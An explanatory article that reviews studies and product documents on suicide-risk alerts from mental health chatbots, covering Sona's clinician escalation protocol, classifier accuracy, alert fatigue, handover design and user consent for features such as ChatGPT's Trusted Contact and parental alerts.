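After software raises an alert, someone has to notice it, contact the patient and decide what to do. Glasner, Michero and Stewart (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, studied this whole process in Sona, a chatbot that supports mental well-being by voice or text. They knew of no earlier description of such a procedure in a mental health chatbot built on generative AI. They are affiliated with Digital Therapeutics, a New York company, and describe the procedure as Sona's standing safety protocol, so this appears to be a developer's account of its own system.

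The researchers recruited American adults as paid participants through Prolific and a similar website, CloudResearch. In April 2026, 624 people completed the PHQ-9 in the app, and in July a new group of 650 did the same. The researchers limited the July group to people with at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety, because they wanted enough disclosures to test detection from conversation as well.

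### The route of an alert

Any answer above zero to item 9 of the PHQ-9 triggered an alert. In July, a safety classifier also raised an alert if it found evidence in a conversation of suicidal thoughts, current or imminent self-harm, or imminent harm to others.

The classifier was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, with instructions written for this task. It received summaries of up to five earlier conversations, but could raise an alert only if there was evidence in the latest one. It analysed each transcript after the conversation ended, so an alert could come well after the sentence that caused it. Until then the user depended on Sona, which was instructed to respond to direct disclosures and to ask a direct safety question when indirect signs, such as hopelessness and social withdrawal, appeared together.

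An alert from the questionnaire went through these steps:

1. The app showed the user a message that someone from the team would contact them, with details of the 988 crisis line.
2. At the same time, the software posted a notice in the clinical team's channel on Slack, a workplace messaging service.
3. The first available clinician claimed the case by adding an emoji of a pair of eyes, so that colleagues knew someone was dealing with it.
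4. The clinician telephoned the user and went through the Ask Suicide-Screening Questions (ASQ), four questions about recent suicidal thoughts and past attempts. A yes to any of them made the result positive and led to a fifth question, about thoughts of suicide at that moment. A yes to the fifth made the result acute.
5. After a positive result, the clinician carried out a fuller safety assessment and, where appropriate, agreed a safety plan with the user for coping with a crisis.
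6. If the result was acute, the clinician tried to keep the user on the phone while a colleague called the user's emergency contact. The team could arrange transport to an emergency department. If it could not confirm that the user was safe, it could ask local services for a welfare check, which is a visit in person.
7. The clinician recorded every attempt and its outcome, and the software kept sending reminders until this was complete.

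If the user did not answer, the clinician emailed crisis resources and called up to three more times over the next three days. In July the team also sent text messages.

The system had no recorded technical failures. All 365 alerts from the two phases appeared in the Slack channel, and all have a documented outcome. But the alerts went only to Sona's own team, because the system does not exchange data with health records. At least 44 of the 73 people whom clinicians reached in July were already receiving mental health care, so most of the 73 got a call from a stranger even though they already had a clinician who knew them.

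### From 284 alerts to one acute case

| | April | July |
|---|---|---|
| People who completed the first questionnaire | 624 | 650 |
| Alerts | 81 | 284 |
| Alerts from conversation | not in use | 50 |
| People who triggered an alert | 81 | 172 |
| People whom clinicians reached | 25 (31%) | 73 (42%) |
| Completed ASQ assessments | 22 | 71 |
| Negative | 15 | 30 |
| Positive but not acute | 7 | 40 |
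| Acute | 0 | 1 |

Clinicians began trying to make contact after an average of 11.2 minutes in April and 11.5 minutes in July. The July average covers only 91 of the 284 alerts, because the researchers could not calculate a time for the rest. The longest wait among those 91 was 58 minutes, so alerts that waited through a weekend are almost certainly missing from the average.

The July team worked around the clock, but only from Monday to Friday. The app presented the questionnaire during those hours, so nearly all questionnaire alerts came then. It could not control when people talked about suicide, and 8 of the 50 alerts from conversation came at a weekend. Glasner and colleagues judge the staffing adequate, which seems fair for a study of 650 people, but a public service that detects crises in conversation would need someone on duty every day.

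Clinicians found it much harder to reach participants than to call them quickly. In April, they emailed the 56 people who had not answered the phone, and only 2 replied. Text messages may explain the higher contact rate in July, since they accounted for 28 of the 98 successful contacts, but the two groups of participants also differed. Clinicians did far better in the trial of an app for body dysmorphic disorder, where they reached the participant within hours after 11 of 12 alerts, according to *The Prevalence and Incidence of Suicidal Thoughts and Behavior*. Those participants had joined a treatment trial for their own condition, so they probably had more reason to answer a call from its clinicians than people who were paid to try a chatbot.

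The 71 assessments in July covered 53 people, so clinicians never completed one for the other 119 of the 172 people who had triggered an alert. An alert from conversation was about twice as likely to lead to an assessment (21 of 50) as one from the questionnaire (50 of 234). People who had just raised the subject themselves may have been more ready to discuss it.

In 30 of the 71 assessments, the person answered no to all four questions. Many of these were probably false alarms, since item 9 also picks up passing thoughts, but some people may have been unwilling to repeat to a stranger on the phone what they had told an app. A positive result is ambiguous too, because a suicide attempt at any time in the past is enough to produce one. In April, two of the seven people with positive results reported a past attempt but no current suicidal thoughts.

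Forty-one assessments in July were positive or acute. Clinicians then completed 24 fuller safety assessments, and 15 people made a safety plan. About 9 per cent of the people who triggered an alert made a plan. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the plans or the calls helped. Of the 83 people who answered item 9 positively at the start and completed the form again after 30 days, 45 then answered "not at all", but some of them would have done so without a call.

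### The person nobody could reach

The person with the acute result had already triggered an alert by answering item 9 positively when they joined the study. Clinicians had tried to reach them by phone, email and text message without success. When they filled in the questionnaire again after 30 days, their answers triggered another alert. They did not pick up the phone, but this time they answered text messages and told the clinician that they were having suicidal thoughts and had made concrete plans.

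The person declined the fuller assessment and the safety plan. The clinician sent them crisis resources, tried unsuccessfully to reach their emergency contact, and then asked the county crisis service for a welfare check. The service coordinated with local police, who visited the person. The person denied any suicidal intent, received information about local services and did not go to hospital. The county service followed up afterwards.

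Nobody knows how much danger this person was in during the month between the two alerts. The first alert counts as having a documented outcome because the rules required only a record of the attempts to reach the patient, not a conversation. A service that reports only how quickly it responds and how many cases it closes would present the first alert as a success.

In July, clinicians could not reach 99 people, but 55 of them talked to the chatbot, Sona, again after the day of their first alert, in 546 conversations altogether. These conversations don't show that the people were safe, but they gave the service chances to ask whether they had seen the clinician's message or would prefer to text. Glasner and colleagues suggest that future studies try having the chatbot ask follow-up questions. They also note that some people may have been avoiding the clinicians, in which case more phone calls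 would achieve little.

### How good was the classifier?

Glasner and colleagues tested the Sona classifier, unchanged, on dialogues from another research group. For *Expert-Level Crisis Detection in Mental Health Conversations*, Byun, Lott and colleagues (2026) had used GPT-5 to turn Reddit posts into 600 dialogues, and four mental health professionals had marked each turn that showed signs of a crisis. The classifier raised an alert for all 58 dialogues with active, ongoing suicidal ideation, a sensitivity of 100 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 93.8 to 100). It raised no alert for 307 of 309 dialogues in a comparison group, a specificity of 99.4 per cent.

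Those two groups contain 367 dialogues, so the test left out the other 233. The comparison group excluded every dialogue with a confirmed ongoing crisis or an early warning sign. The figures therefore do not cover someone who wishes to be dead but has no plan, or someone who only hints at suicidal thoughts. About half of the comparison dialogues described a past crisis, so they were not all small talk. But most of the past crises in the collection concern abuse, assault or harassment, which are easier to distinguish from present suicidal intent than an ambiguous remark about not wanting to be here.

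Byun and colleagues' results show how much harder the unclear cases are. They asked models to name the type of crisis and the exact turn at which it emerged. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored best, with an F1 of 0.57. Its score rose to 0.70 when the label could be attached to any turn, and to 0.75 when early warnings no longer counted. In one dialogue, a user mentioned being 100 days clean, which the clinicians took as a sign of an earlier crisis. All six models compared on that example missed it. In another, a user described an ex-partner's abuse in the past tense, and all six labelled it as past although the clinicians considered it ongoing, a mistake that could lead a service to overlook an urgent case.

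Even with the high specificity found in the Sona test, many alerts in ordinary use would be false alarms. If 1 conversation in 100 contained active suicidal thoughts, about 61 per cent of alerts would be correct. If specificity were 97.7 per cent, the lower end of its confidence interval, only about 30 per cent of alerts would be correct.

Clinicians also looked for missed cases in the live conversations by reviewing participants whose conversations had triggered an alert or who had answered item 9 positively. They found no further cases of active suicidal ideation. This check could not find people who had hidden their thoughts on the form and only hinted at them in conversation. Glasner and colleagues acknowledge that they could not estimate how many disclosures the classifier missed.

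### Staff who watch the conversations

Sona's clinicians became involved when an alert arrived. The researchers who tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot developed at Dartmouth College, supervised it more closely. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and their co-authors assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder either to use Therabot or to wait. The 106 people in the Therabot group received daily prompts for four weeks, then kept access without prompts for four more.

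In *The Generative AI Therapy Chatbot Will See You Now*, Hepburn describes how clinicians and researchers reviewed replies from the chatbot, Therabot. If it had sent something inappropriate, such as medical advice, they contacted the participant to correct it. When a separate model detected signs of a crisis, a flashing button offered a direct connection to emergency services or a crisis line, and a member of the care team called or texted the participant to assess the risk. Therabot continued the conversation throughout, even if the participant refused the calls.

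Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct the chatbot. An alert system that checks only the user's messages would not detect the chatbot's errors, which prompted almost half of the interventions. Nicholas Jacobson, the study's senior author, told Hepburn that the crisis model sometimes reacted to people who mentioned death but did not intend to act on the thought.

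Twenty-eight interventions are manageable in a trial of 106 people. Those who used Therabot sent an average of 260 messages each, or about 26,000 in total, and someone had to review Therabot's replies. A service with 100,000 similar users would receive about 26 million messages and require about 26,000 interventions over the same period. It could review only a sample of the conversations, but that would not be the supervision the trial tested.

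Participants' symptoms improved more with Therabot than on the waiting list. No group used the chatbot without supervisors, so the improvement can't be attributed to the chatbot alone. Michael Heinz, the first author, argues in Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) that no generative AI agent is ready to work fully autonomously in mental health, and that a study team must be able to intervene, immediately if needed.

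Other trials reported hardly any work for supervisors. In *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, 8 per cent of participants triggered an alert and none needed a phone call. The therapists in *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care* could monitor a student chatbot's exchanges and receive alerts, but there were no alerts. The wellness chatbot pilot had excluded higher-risk users, including people with suicidal thoughts, so its results are weak evidence of the workload among patients for whom alerts would matter most.

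### Do warnings to therapists help patients?

An alert about deterioration usually allows more time than one about suicide, and it can go to a therapist who already knows the patient. Routine outcome monitoring, which warns therapists when a patient is "not on track", also provides much better evidence on what happens after an alert. *Using Progress Feedback to Enhance Treatment Outcomes* (De Jong, Douglas and colleagues, 2024) reviewed ten meta-analyses of such feedback.

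The largest of these covered 58 studies and found an effect on symptoms of d = 0.15 for all patients and 0.17 for those not on track, where d is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. If PHQ-9 scores have a standard deviation of 6, an effect of 0.15 is about 0.9 points. A meaningful change for one patient is usually taken to be five points, but the much smaller effect could still be worthwhile across a large service because feedback is inexpensive. Feedback also reduced dropout. Based on the reported odds ratio, if 20 in 100 patients would leave treatment early without feedback, about 17 would leave early with it.

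Therapists need such help because they are poor at predicting who will get worse. In a study described in the review, Hannan and colleagues asked clinicians which of their 550 patients would deteriorate. They named 3, but 40 deteriorated. In a later trial, therapists who received feedback without warnings remained over-optimistic about their patients, while those who also received warnings and practical support had lowered their expectations by the tenth session.

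Practical support seems to matter a great deal. Some systems add questionnaires, instructions or videos that help a therapist find out what is going wrong, perhaps a weak working relationship or low motivation. When therapists had these tools, meta-analyses found effects of 0.35 to 0.49 for patients not on track, two to three times the effect in the largest analysis. One trial found a benefit when the groups differed only in access to the warning signal, but the therapists who received it had also learned how to deal with obstacles to improvement together with their supervisors. Other recent studies found no benefit from signals alone and suggest that signals can be demoralising when nobody explains how to respond.

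De Jong and colleagues also report weaker results for the most severely ill patients. Studies of inpatients with personality disorders and of people with severe mood disorders found no benefit and sometimes possible harm. This is a concern for any system whose alerts are mostly about people with severe depression. The trials are also often of poor quality. Many measured success with the same questionnaire that produced the feedback, so patients may have learned to pay attention to it or to give the answers their therapist hoped for.

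All these patients were in treatment, and the warnings about them came from questionnaires. An agent's estimates contain larger errors, so more of its warnings would be wrong, and even accurate warnings have only a modest effect on average. Developers who cite this literature to support passive detection should therefore expect an effect below 0.15 unless they also give therapists a way to act on the warnings.

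### Pop-ups and passive alerts

A clinician also has to notice the alert. Walsh and colleagues tested two ways of presenting one in the Vanderbilt neurology clinics, where software flagged patients with a raised estimated risk of a suicide attempt. For a random half of the flagged visits, a pop-up on the clinician's screen suggested an assessment. For the other half, the words "elevated suicide risk score" appeared in a panel beside the patient's record, and clinicians could move the pointer over them to see the same options as in the pop-up.

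| | Pop-up | Passive alert | Previous year, no alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with a similar predicted risk | 289 | 307 | 832 |
| Clinician chose to assess suicide risk | 121 (42%) | 12 (4%) | not recorded |
| Assessment documented in the notes | 63 (22%) | 11 (4%) | 64 (8%) |

The difference between the two alerts is too large to be due to chance. The passive alert may even have been worse than none, because clinicians had documented twice the share of assessments the year before. Walsh and colleagues randomised visits rather than clinicians, so the same clinician could see a pop-up for one patient and the passive alert for another. Some may have taken the absence of a pop-up as a sign that nothing was wrong. This explanation is speculative, and the comparison with the previous year is weaker evidence than the randomised comparison.

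The 42 per cent may also overstate how often clinicians assessed patients. It counts visits in which the clinician clicked that they would assess the patient, but only 63 of those 121 visits have an assessment in the notes. In the other 58, the clinician may have asked and written nothing down, or may have clicked just to close the window. Even with a pop-up, clinicians decided to assess the patient after fewer than half of the alerts.

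The trial was far too small to detect an effect on suicide. It shows that a pop-up changes what clinicians do, which is necessary but not sufficient for helping patients. An agent could avoid interrupting anyone by leaving a note in the record for the next appointment, but if clinicians respond to it as they did to the passive alert, they will act on about one note in 25.

### Alert fatigue

Walsh and colleagues acknowledge alert fatigue as the main disadvantage of interruptive alerts such as pop-ups. They cite a focus-group study in which clinicians preferred passive alerts but admitted that they might overlook them. Walsh, quoted by AJMC (2025), argued that health systems have to balance the effectiveness of pop-ups against such downsides.

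The trial did not measure alert fatigue and could hardly have detected it, because its 71 clinicians saw only 289 pop-ups in six months. That is about four each, or one every six or seven weeks. A clinician who receives ten chatbot alerts every morning may respond quite differently, so we should not assume that the 42 per cent figure applies to them.

In Sona's July figures, 650 people produced 284 alerts in about a month. At that rate, 100,000 users would produce about 43,700 alerts a month, or more than 1,400 a day. If each alert took a clinician half an hour, a service would need about 90 clinicians working eight hours every day. Alerts from conversation alone would come to about 7,700 a month and require 16 clinicians. The July participants were selected for having symptoms, so a general wellness app would have fewer alerts per user, while an app for depressed people could have more.

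Most of these clinicians' calls would go unanswered, and very few would uncover an emergency. Only one of 71 assessments had an acute result (1.4 per cent, confidence interval 0.04 to 7.6 per cent). A clinician could go for weeks without finding an emergency, and people stop expecting one under those conditions.

Glasner and colleagues propose giving everyone the ASQ on screen first. A clinician would call at once only if the result was acute. People with a positive but non-acute result would receive safety-planning resources, and the service would coordinate with their existing clinician if they had one. If everyone had answered the form as they answered the clinicians, only one of the 71 completed assessments would have led to an urgent call. But people might answer a form differently, and Glasner and colleagues say the on-screen version needs testing before use. The rule would also not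 help someone who ignores the form. However, the only person with an acute result had ignored the phone and replied in writing, which is a point in favour of asking on screen.

### When the response does harm

An unwanted welfare check can bring police officers to the home of someone who confided in a chatbot. Involuntary admission takes away a person's liberty, and they may also lose work, money or the willingness to seek help again. Glasner and colleagues warn that sending people to emergency services can undermine trust and infringe their autonomy. They recommend involving a patient's existing clinician instead when that is safe.

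This warning is based on reasoning rather than measurement. The Sona team requested one welfare check and sent nobody to hospital, and Walsh and colleagues recorded no psychiatric admissions. Neither study can show how often such interventions harm people who did not need them or save people who did.

Sona's one welfare check is hard to interpret. The person told a clinician by text message that they had concrete plans for suicide, but said during the visit that they had no suicidal intent. The danger may have passed by then, or they may have said whatever would make the police leave. If they said it to make the police leave, the visit ended the only honest conversation anyone had had with them. The clinician's decision was still reasonable, because the person had disclosed a plan and refused further help, and their emergency contact could not be reached.

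Visiting everyone who failed to answer would have been much harder to justify. In July, 1 of the 53 people who completed an assessment was acutely suicidal. If the rate were the same among the 99 people whom clinicians never reached, visiting them all would have found about two people in acute danger and disturbed 97 others. This estimate is very rough, because it depends on a single case and people who avoid calls may be at higher risk. But not answering calls after a positive answer to item 9 is weak evidence of an emergency, and the Sona team did not treat it as one.

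Jacobson's reason for letting Therabot continue after someone refuses help is similar. He wants people to keep using a tool they are already willing to use, and fears that ending the conversation could have serious consequences. No trial has compared the two policies. His argument is persuasive for people who are distressed but in no immediate danger. It is weaker for someone with a suicide plan, because continuing the conversation may make the situation seem more under control than it is.

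Both systems sensibly leave the decision about emergency services to a person. Sona's classifier only alerts a clinician, who judges how acute the risk is. This keeps the threshold for a phone call low without lowering the threshold for a police visit.

### What a usable handover contains

The clinician who receives an alert needs enough information to act without reading months of conversation. None of these studies tested different versions of a handover, so the reasons for including each part come from what went wrong, or could have gone wrong, in the systems described above.

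The clinician should see the evidence itself, when the person wrote it, and enough of the surrounding conversation to recognise a joke or a quotation. A label such as "high risk" does not show whether the alert came from a form, a direct statement or a vague hint. The handover should also state whether the agent asked about current suicidal thoughts and what the person answered, because chatbots often fail to ask.

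Uncertainty is most useful to a clinician when expressed as the share of similar past alerts in the same service that turned out to be correct. The Vanderbilt risk estimates, for example, were very probably much too high. A clinician could have seen this from the record of past alerts, but not from the estimate alone.

The patient's wishes include how to be contacted and whom to involve. The person with Sona's acute result answered texts but not calls. Many others already had a clinician, and some patients may want a friend or relative to hear first.

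Naming an owner for each case keeps team members from assuming that a colleague has taken it. Sona's emoji does this with very little effort, but only if someone is there to add it. The handover therefore also needs a deadline, after which the case passes automatically to another person. The deadline should account for nights and weekends.

How to respond when people do not answer needs the most thought, because more than half of the people who triggered an alert in both phases of the Sona study did not answer. Research protocols often set a fixed number of calls. In *Measuring Mental Health in 2 Brazilian University Centers*, the health team calls again every day for three days, and if a person declines the care it offers, the researchers record the refusal and end the monitoring. This rule is clear and respects a refusal, but it treats someone who once wrote about a passing thought of suicide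 the same as someone with a plan. It would be better to decide in advance, for each level of evidence, when to try another way of reaching the person, when the agent should raise the matter again and who may decide on a welfare check.

The table shows what a handover could contain in an invented case.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Evidence | At 22:40 on Saturday the user wrote that their family would be better off without them. The agent asked about suicidal thoughts, and the user changed the subject. The three messages before and after are attached. |
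| Uncertainty | Of the last 100 alerts like this one, 40 involved current suicidal thoughts and 2 were emergencies. Nobody knows whether this user has a plan. |
| Patient's wishes | Prefers text messages. Wants their therapist to know before any relative does. |
| Owner | The psychologist on duty has accepted the case. |
| Deadline | First message by 23:00. If there is no record of one by then, the case passes to the second clinician on duty. |
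| If there is no answer | Call at 23:15 and again in the morning. If the user opens the app, the agent offers a conversation with the clinician by text. Only the psychologist can request a welfare check, and only with further evidence of danger. |

A handover about deterioration can be slower than an emergency one. It should give the therapist the estimates from several weeks, with their margins of error, and a recent questionnaire if there is one. The deadline can be the next appointment, or a few days if that is too far away. The handover should suggest what to explore with the patient instead of listing emergency steps, since therapists seem to achieve more with a warning when it comes with practical help.

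## What patients consent to

A clinic can follow a patient's wishes about alerts only if someone has asked the patient about them in advance. Many digital services ask for consent once, with an "I agree" button at sign-up that covers everything the company may later do with a conversation. A patient who agrees may be happy for software to look for signs of depression but not for staff to read the conversation, and may welcome a call from a clinician but not want the clinician to call their mother.

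Researchers have written more about keeping data private than about letting patients decide. *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care* (Rahsepar Meadi, Sillekens and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 101 articles about chatbots as therapists. Of these, 62 discussed privacy and confidentiality and only 12 discussed autonomy.

### Five permissions

The single button usually merges five permissions. The last column of the table gives what a patient should keep after refusing each one.

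| Permission | What the patient allows | What should still work after a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis | Software estimates depression or risk from conversations | Ordinary conversation, including crisis line details if the user mentions suicide |
| Human reading | Staff read some of the conversations | Automatic estimates, and help that appears on the screen |
| Contact | A clinician calls or writes to the patient | Estimates that the patient can see, and a button to request a call |
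| Telling someone else | The service informs a relative, a friend or an outside clinician | Calls and messages to the patient |
| Reuse | The company uses the data for research or to train models | Everything |

An estimate of a user's depression can reveal something they did not choose to tell the agent, so the analysis may need their permission even though they typed the words themselves. *The ethical aspects of integrating sentiment and emotion analysis in chatbots* (2024) cites Skorburg and Friesen, who argued for this reason that making predictions from the emotions recorded in clinical notes, without patients' consent, could violate their privacy. A user who asks for help with a spreadsheet at 3 am has not disclosed a symptom, as they would by saying they can't sleep, but software could still count the hour as a sign of depression.

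Refusing one permission can make another less useful. If a patient lets a clinician call but not read the conversation, the clinician won't know whether a suicide plan or a joke triggered the alert. The service should explain this when the patient makes the choice.

Permission to reuse data is the easiest to separate from the others, because no patient's present care depends on it. OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT* describes a separate setting for whether a teenager's conversations may be used to improve its models, and this setting does not affect safety alerts. Patients can have good reasons to agree, such as supporting research like the audit of 20,000 Ash conversations, which used data that people had consented to share. Withdrawing this permission has less effect than withdrawing the others, because a company can stop using someone's data in future but can't easily remove what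 a trained model has already learned from it.

### Samaritans Radar, Facebook and Crisis Text Line

Three earlier disputes arose when a service skipped one of these permissions. In October 2014 Samaritans, a British charity that runs a helpline, launched Samaritans Radar, an app that emailed its users when someone they followed on Twitter posted a phrase that might indicate distress. The people whose posts it analysed had not agreed to this, and the app did not tell them.

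Samaritans argued that the posts were already public and that a friend might otherwise miss a cry for help. Critics replied that a stalker or bully could sign up as easily as a friend, and would learn when their target was most vulnerable. This objection would have held even if every alert had been correct. The app asked for consent from the follower who would receive the alerts, when it should have asked the person in distress. Samaritans suspended the app in early November, less than two weeks after the launch, and later closed it for good.

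Facebook began using software in 2017 to look for posts and live videos that suggested a risk of suicide. Staff review what the software flags and can ask the emergency services to check on the person. Users could not opt out, and the best argument for this is that the people in most danger might be the first to opt out. Facebook's parent company, Meta, is now also building ways to alert first responders about conversations with its chatbot, Meta AI, according to its *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress in Conversations* (2026). Meta says it made over 19,000 referrals to emergency services last year because of posts on Facebook and Instagram.

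That is a large number of visits to people who had not asked for them. Some may have saved lives. Meta did not say in its announcement how many of the people were in danger or what happened to them afterwards, so outsiders can't judge whether the benefit justified overriding their choice. A company has a stronger duty to publish its results when it does not let people refuse.

The third dispute concerned the reuse of conversation data. Crisis Text Line is an American charity whose counsellors support people by text message. In January 2022 Politico reported that the charity had shared data from these conversations with Loris, a customer service software company it had founded. The charity had removed names and other identifying details, and its terms of service disclosed the sharing. It argued that the arrangement would help pay for the crisis line. It ended the arrangement within days of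 the report and asked Loris to delete the data.

Anonymising the data made texters harder to recognise, but many critics objected to what the data was used for. People had written in a crisis to get help, and few would have expected their words to improve a sales tool. Their consent was weaker still because hardly anyone in that state reads long terms of service. A service that wants to reuse such conversations could ask for consent some days later, when refusing wouldn't seem to put the person's help at risk.

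### A notice that people did not believe

Clinicians for the chatbot Sona called people after an alert. Before the first questionnaire, the app told participants that a member of the care team would phone them, or try to reach them another way, if they reported symptoms that raised safety concerns. Glasner and colleagues later interviewed seven people who had triggered an alert in July, four through the questionnaire and three through conversation.

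The interviewees appreciated the call, even when they felt they did not need it. One said it made them respect the app more, because it meant someone was monitoring what they told it. Another felt that "people were concerned about me". But several were surprised, including some who remembered seeing the notice. "I didn't think you guys would actually do it," one said, explaining that other apps had led them to expect an automated message at most.

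These people had received the information, and some remembered it, but they had not expected it to apply to them. One interviewee suggested a separate page at sign-up, outside the terms of service, with a plain warning that "we might call you if we think it's necessary". Another wanted to know how soon a call might come. A third had been uneasy about giving emergency contact numbers to a stranger on the phone, and said more warning would have helped.

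A service could also check whether users have understood. It could show them an example alert and the phone number a clinician would call from, then ask what would happen if they mentioned suicide. A wrong answer would show that the page needs rewriting. The same check would help with the analysis permission, because users may expect a call about their answers to a form without realising that software also checks every finished conversation.

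Seven interviews are enough to show that a notice can fail in this way, but not how often it does or whether people in general welcome the calls. If a third of those called had resented it, seven randomly chosen interviews would still include none of them about once in 17 attempts. These interviewees were not chosen at random. The published comments come from people whom clinicians had reached, so anyone who avoided the calls is missing. Each interviewee also received a $50 gift card and was talking to the app's developer. The study did not compare different notices, so the separate page is a sensible suggestion that still needs testing.

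### How Trusted Contact works

OpenAI's Trusted Contact, the optional ChatGPT feature that can alert a friend or relative, asks for permission to tell someone else separately from the general terms. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) and the help page *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* describe these steps:

1. An adult user names one other adult in the settings.
2. That person receives an invitation explaining the role and has a week to accept. The feature stays off until they do.
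3. If automated systems detect talk of suicide that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. It encourages the user to get in touch with the contact themselves and suggests ways to begin.
4. Trained staff review the conversation, usually within an hour if OpenAI meets its target.
5. If the reviewers see a serious concern, the contact receives a short message that suicide came up in a potentially concerning way, with a request to check in. It contains no details or transcripts of the chat.
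6. The user can change or remove the contact at any time, and the contact can withdraw.

Letting the person at risk choose who is alerted corrects the main fault of Samaritans Radar. According to OpenAI, staff do not review a conversation for this feature unless the user has received the warning in step 3. The warning also gives the user a chance to speak to the contact first, which may be better for both of them than a message from a company. OpenAI does not explain whether removing the contact after the warning would stop the alert.

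The feature does not ask users for permission to analyze their conversations. ChatGPT also looks for signs of risk in the conversations of users who have not turned the feature on, and OpenAI told NPR that the chatbot may suggest setting up a contact when it finds them. Users can also easily misunderstand what triggers an alert. In May OpenAI described the trigger as talk of self-harm, but the help page mentions only suicide, so someone who turned the feature on because they self-harm may be relying on an alert that will never be sent.

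Few people will benefit from ChatGPT's crisis feature if they don't know it exists. For NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), a reporter asked her editor and several other users, and none had seen a prompt about it. A colleague who opened a new account wasn't told about it during set-up. When she asked the voice version, it suggested she might be thinking of another app. OpenAI reported "good adoption" without giving numbers, and said it was working on adding the feature to voice.

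### Alerts to parents

ChatGPT's alerts to parents require linked accounts. Either the parent or the teenager sends an invitation, and the other has to accept it. Safety notifications are then on by default. Either can unlink the accounts, but the parent is notified if the teenager does. As with Trusted Contact, trained staff review the case and the alert contains no transcript.

| | Trusted Contact | ChatGPT alerts to parents | Sona's alerts to clinicians |
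|---|---|---|---|
| Who turns it on | The user | Parent and teenager, by linking accounts | The company, for everyone |
| Who receives the alert | A friend or relative whom the user chose | The linked parent | Clinicians whom the user has never met |
| Warning to the user | Before staff review the conversation | None described in OpenAI's guide | Before the questionnaire, and on the screen after a positive answer |
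| What the recipient can do | Check in and encourage the user to get help | Talk to the teenager, arrange care | Assess the risk, agree a safety plan, request a welfare check |

A friend who gets an alert knows the person but receives no evidence and has no training, whereas a clinician can judge the danger but doesn't know the person. OpenAI tells contacts that they are not responsible for keeping the user safe, which is fair to them but also means nobody has taken charge of the case. Neither kind of alert goes to a therapist the patient may already have.

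Parents differ from both because they have authority over the teenager and may be part of the problem. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) accepts that some alerts will be false and argues that letting a parent step in is better than staying silent. Meta takes the same view for parents who supervise a teenager's Instagram account. Its staff review every chat the software flags and alert the parent if the teenager's intention is ambiguous. In October 2026 Meta extended a separate alert, for repeated searches about self-harm, from Instagram to Facebook (Bell, 2026, *Meta will now alert parents if teens 'repeatedly' search for self-harm content*).

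This argument is convincing where a false alarm leads to an awkward but kind conversation. It is weaker for a teenager who fears their parents, or who had confided something about their sexuality that the alert prompts their parents to ask about. The effects can last longer than those of a mistaken call from a clinician, because the parents will remember what they learned. Letting the teenager name another adult, such as an aunt or a school counsellor, would deal with some of these cases.

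Families also need to know how often the alerts fail. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that testers wrote explicitly about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no alert arrived. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputed the findings and defended its process for linking accounts.

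Sensitivity cannot be calculated as two alerts out of 450 prompts (0.4 per cent), because one conversation contains many prompts and not all of them would justify an alert. But if the tests were sound, the absence of alerts for a dozen accounts with explicit statements is a serious failure. A parent who has agreed to receive alerts may be reassured when none arrives, and the linking process includes no warning against this.

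### What people who have recovered want

Coenen, Maerevoet and colleagues (2025), in *Requirements and Concerns of Individuals Remitted From Depression*, asked 17 people in Belgium about a planned app to detect early signs of relapse. The app would combine short mood questionnaires with data from a phone and smartwatch. The participants tried the questionnaires for two days, then discussed the app in three groups.

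The patients wanted to choose which data the app collected, and which clinicians could see each part of it and when. If the app detected a relapse, they wanted to decide for themselves whether to contact their clinician. They considered location the most sensitive data, followed by the types of app they used. Mood questionnaires raised fewer privacy concerns because their link to depression was obvious. They said they would be less reluctant to share the other data if someone explained what it was for.

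Participants also wanted explanations in small steps, when relevant and on request, instead of a long text at installation. After a warning, they wanted to know which data had caused it, and they wanted to be told honestly how accurate the app was. For the detectors described so far, that would mean telling users that many warnings of deterioration will be wrong.

Some of these wishes conflict. Many participants preferred not to see their own results because they feared it would make them feel worse. One explained that a report of worse sleep might make it harder to sleep. Some suggested that only their clinician should see the results, but others worried about a clinician confronting them with the data. A single default would suit some patients badly, which is a good reason to ask each patient what they prefer.

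Some participants would install the app when depressed and delete it once they felt better, which is a problem because a relapse detector has to run while people are well. Deleting the app is also a way of withdrawing consent, and it may be reasonable, since the questionnaires had reminded people of a bad time in their lives and many said answering them made them feel worse.

The findings are most useful as a list of things to ask patients. Fourteen of the 17 participants were women, all were White, and their average age was 28. The researchers collected no phone or watch data from them, so the participants gave their views on passive detection without having experienced it. People who are currently depressed may want something different.

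### Acting without consent in immediate danger

The argument for overriding a refusal is strongest when someone may die within hours, because death rules out every later choice. Suicidal crises often pass, and most people who survive an attempt do not go on to die by suicide, so a person who refuses help may later be glad to have received it. Therapists commonly make an exception to confidentiality for this reason and explain it at the start of treatment.

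However, a rule that permits action when a patient is in imminent danger in practice permits it whenever someone believes the patient is. If the detector is often wrong, it can flag many times more patients than are actually in danger, and those wrongly flagged had no say in whether action was taken.

Both arguments are partly right, and which should prevail depends on the quality of the evidence. A refusal deserves less weight when the patient has told a clinician about a concrete plan, as in Sona's one welfare check, than when the evidence is a positive answer on a form or a high classifier score. Even when a patient has disclosed a plan, staff should try less intrusive options first.

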